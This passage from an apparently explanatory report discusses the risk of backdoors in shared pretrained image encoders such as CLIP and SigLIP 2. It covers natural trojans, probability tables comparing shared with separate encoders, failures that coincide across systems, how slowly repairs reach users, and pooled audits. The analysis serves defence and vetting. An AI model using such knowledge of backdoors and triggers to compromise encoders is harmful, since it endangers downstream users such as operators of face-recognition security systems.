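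Such links can form without an attacker. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call them "natural" trojans in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which concludes a US intelligence community research programme. They give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. Someone who discovers a natural trojan can exploit it much like a planted one, so finding a trigger in a public encoder would not prove that anyone had tampered with it.

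The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. Existing detectors miss some kinds of trigger, and nobody seems to have searched the weights of public image encoders on the scale of Ali and Case's scan. There is no sound estimate of how likely a given encoder is to have a backdoor.

### Ten classifiers on one encoder

Even without knowing that probability, one can compare shared and separate encoders. Suppose ten classifiers use one encoder, which has a probability p of containing a backdoor that works in all ten. Alternatively, each classifier has its own encoder with the same probability p, independently of the others. The expected number of compromised classifiers is 10p either way, but

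$$P_{\text{shared}}(\text{all ten}) = p \qquad P_{\text{separate}}(\text{all ten}) = p^{10}$$

With p = 1%, chosen only for illustration, the results are:

| | One shared encoder | Ten separate encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number compromised | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is compromised | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all ten are compromised | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |

Sharing an encoder is safer if even one compromised classifier would be a disaster, because separate encoders make that almost ten times as likely. But when classifiers serve as backups for one another, sharing increases the risk. For example, the sign company might run three classifiers and accept any answer that at least two of them give. If they share an encoder, an attacker has a 1% chance of being able to control the vote. With three separate encoders, the chance that at least two have a backdoor is only 0.03%, and the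 attacker would also need triggers that work together.

Not every classifier inherits its encoder's backdoor, because the user's task and any fine-tuning also affect whether it carries over. If each of the ten classifiers has a 70% chance of inheriting it, independently of the others, the expected number compromised falls to 0.07, whether they share an encoder or use separate ones. The chance that all ten are compromised is then 0.028% with a shared encoder, still far higher than with separate ones. Even if all ten were compromised, they would fail at the same moment only if the attacker got a triggered image into all ten systems.

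The tiny probability for separate encoders also holds only if they are compromised independently. Suppose a fifth of the 1% risk comes from events that would affect all ten, such as the theft of the account one supplier uses to publish them. The chance that all ten are compromised is then about 0.2%. Ten encoders from one supplier may therefore offer much less protection than ten from unrelated suppliers.

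### Evidence from ordinary errors

Nobody has observed an encoder backdoor causing simultaneous failures in real use. The closest evidence comes from research on algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that share parts. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the basic theory from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in which a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off overall because the mistakes coincide.

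*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether shared components make the same people receive bad outcomes from every system. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results for both images and text, and how users adapted the model significantly affected the outcome. This resembles the backdoor tests, in which fine-tuning often removed backdoors that survived when the encoder was kept frozen.

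Using different models does not guarantee different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models agreed with each other more than with the correct answers, especially if they were large or came from the same company. However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much agreement to expect depends on the chosen baseline, since two models may miss the same question because it is hard. The effect of a backdoor is easier to separate from that of difficulty, because researchers can put the same trigger on the same images and compare the results with a clean encoder's.

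Attacks on untampered encoders give more direct evidence about images. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a universal weakness in CLIP that also affects vision-language models. In *VEAttack* (2025), small image changes computed for the encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 rarely worked against models with other encoders. Using different encoders can therefore limit how far an attack spreads, though a planted backdoor may behave differently from an existing weakness.

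### Users with different stakes

The same encoders appear in tasks of very different importance. *From Visual to Multimodal* (2026) tests encoders including CLIP and SigLIP 2 for identifying individual animals, where a mistake may be a nuisance. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) tests 24 frozen encoders, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, for detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition system, such as by showing it a printed photograph. A mistake in this task could let in an intruder.

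Someone who uses the encoder to identify animals has little reason to pay for a security audit, and wouldn't notice a backdoor aimed at the face system unless its trigger appeared in an animal picture. Millions of downloads therefore give the operator of the face system little assurance that the encoder is safe. That operator may also be more vulnerable to a backdoor, because the face tests leave the encoder frozen, while the animal tests retrain its last five blocks, which might weaken a backdoor.

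OpenAI intended CLIP for research. Its model card lists all deployed uses as out of scope, and surveillance and facial recognition as out of scope regardless of performance. Nothing in the downloaded file enforces these limits.

### When only some users update

If a supplier replaced a tampered encoder with a repaired one, the copies already in use would not change. For example, *LibreSigLIP2so400m-cls* is a classifier derived from one specific version of SigLIP 2. A later repair by Google would not reach the classifier's users until its maintainers rebuilt it and the users downloaded the new version.

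Distributing a repaired encoder takes another step when there are versions for particular hardware. openEuler distributes a version of SigLIP 2 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Renesas is preparing SigLIP for its R-Car automotive chips. Someone would have to convert the repaired encoder again for each platform, and a carmaker might then have to test the whole system before installing the new version.

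A model that loads its encoder when it runs, such as *betaearth-dinov3-vitl16*, could get a repaired encoder sooner if it fetched the new version. But the repair might slightly change the features of ordinary images, so the user might have to retrain the head. Some users may never hear of the problem, since Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

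### The case for auditing one encoder well

The strongest argument for sharing an encoder is that its users can pool their effort to vet it. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet outside models and datasets, and recommend a dedicated testing team or a certification body. Ten organisations sharing one encoder could pay for a much more thorough examination than each could afford for an encoder of its own.

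Suppose the encoders in the earlier example again have a 1% chance of tampering that affects every classifier. An organisation on its own can afford one detector, which catches 70% of backdoors. The group can afford three, each with the same detection rate and independent of the others. If a detector flags an encoder, users replace it with a clean one.

| After the audit | One shared encoder, three detectors | Ten separate encoders, one detector each |
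|---|---|---|
| Expected number compromised | 0.0027 | 0.03 |
| Chance that at least one is compromised | 0.027% | 3.0% |
| Chance that all ten are compromised | 0.027% | about 6 × 10⁻²⁶ |

The joint audit reduces the expected number of compromised classifiers to less than a tenth of the number expected with separate audits. However, sharing the encoder leaves a much higher chance that all ten are compromised. The joint audit's advantage shrinks if the three detectors tend to miss the same triggers.

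An audit can cover every identical copy of a file. The software described in *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* checks a downloaded copy by its SHA-256 hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. An auditor could publish the hash of the file it tested so that users could confirm theirs is the same. A matching hash would not rule out a backdoor that the auditor had missed. Converted and fine-tuned versions have different hashes, so their users would need another way to confirm what they have.

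Auditors often have to work without the training data. OpenAI has said it will not release CLIP's dataset. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Even with the data, an auditor could not rule out later changes to the weights.

A shared audit also needs someone to organise and pay for it, and each user may assume that another has already checked such a popular encoder. An effective audit would also need the users' help. If the sign company, the mapping company and the archive all gave the auditor their models' heads, the auditor could try every suspected trigger on all three tasks.
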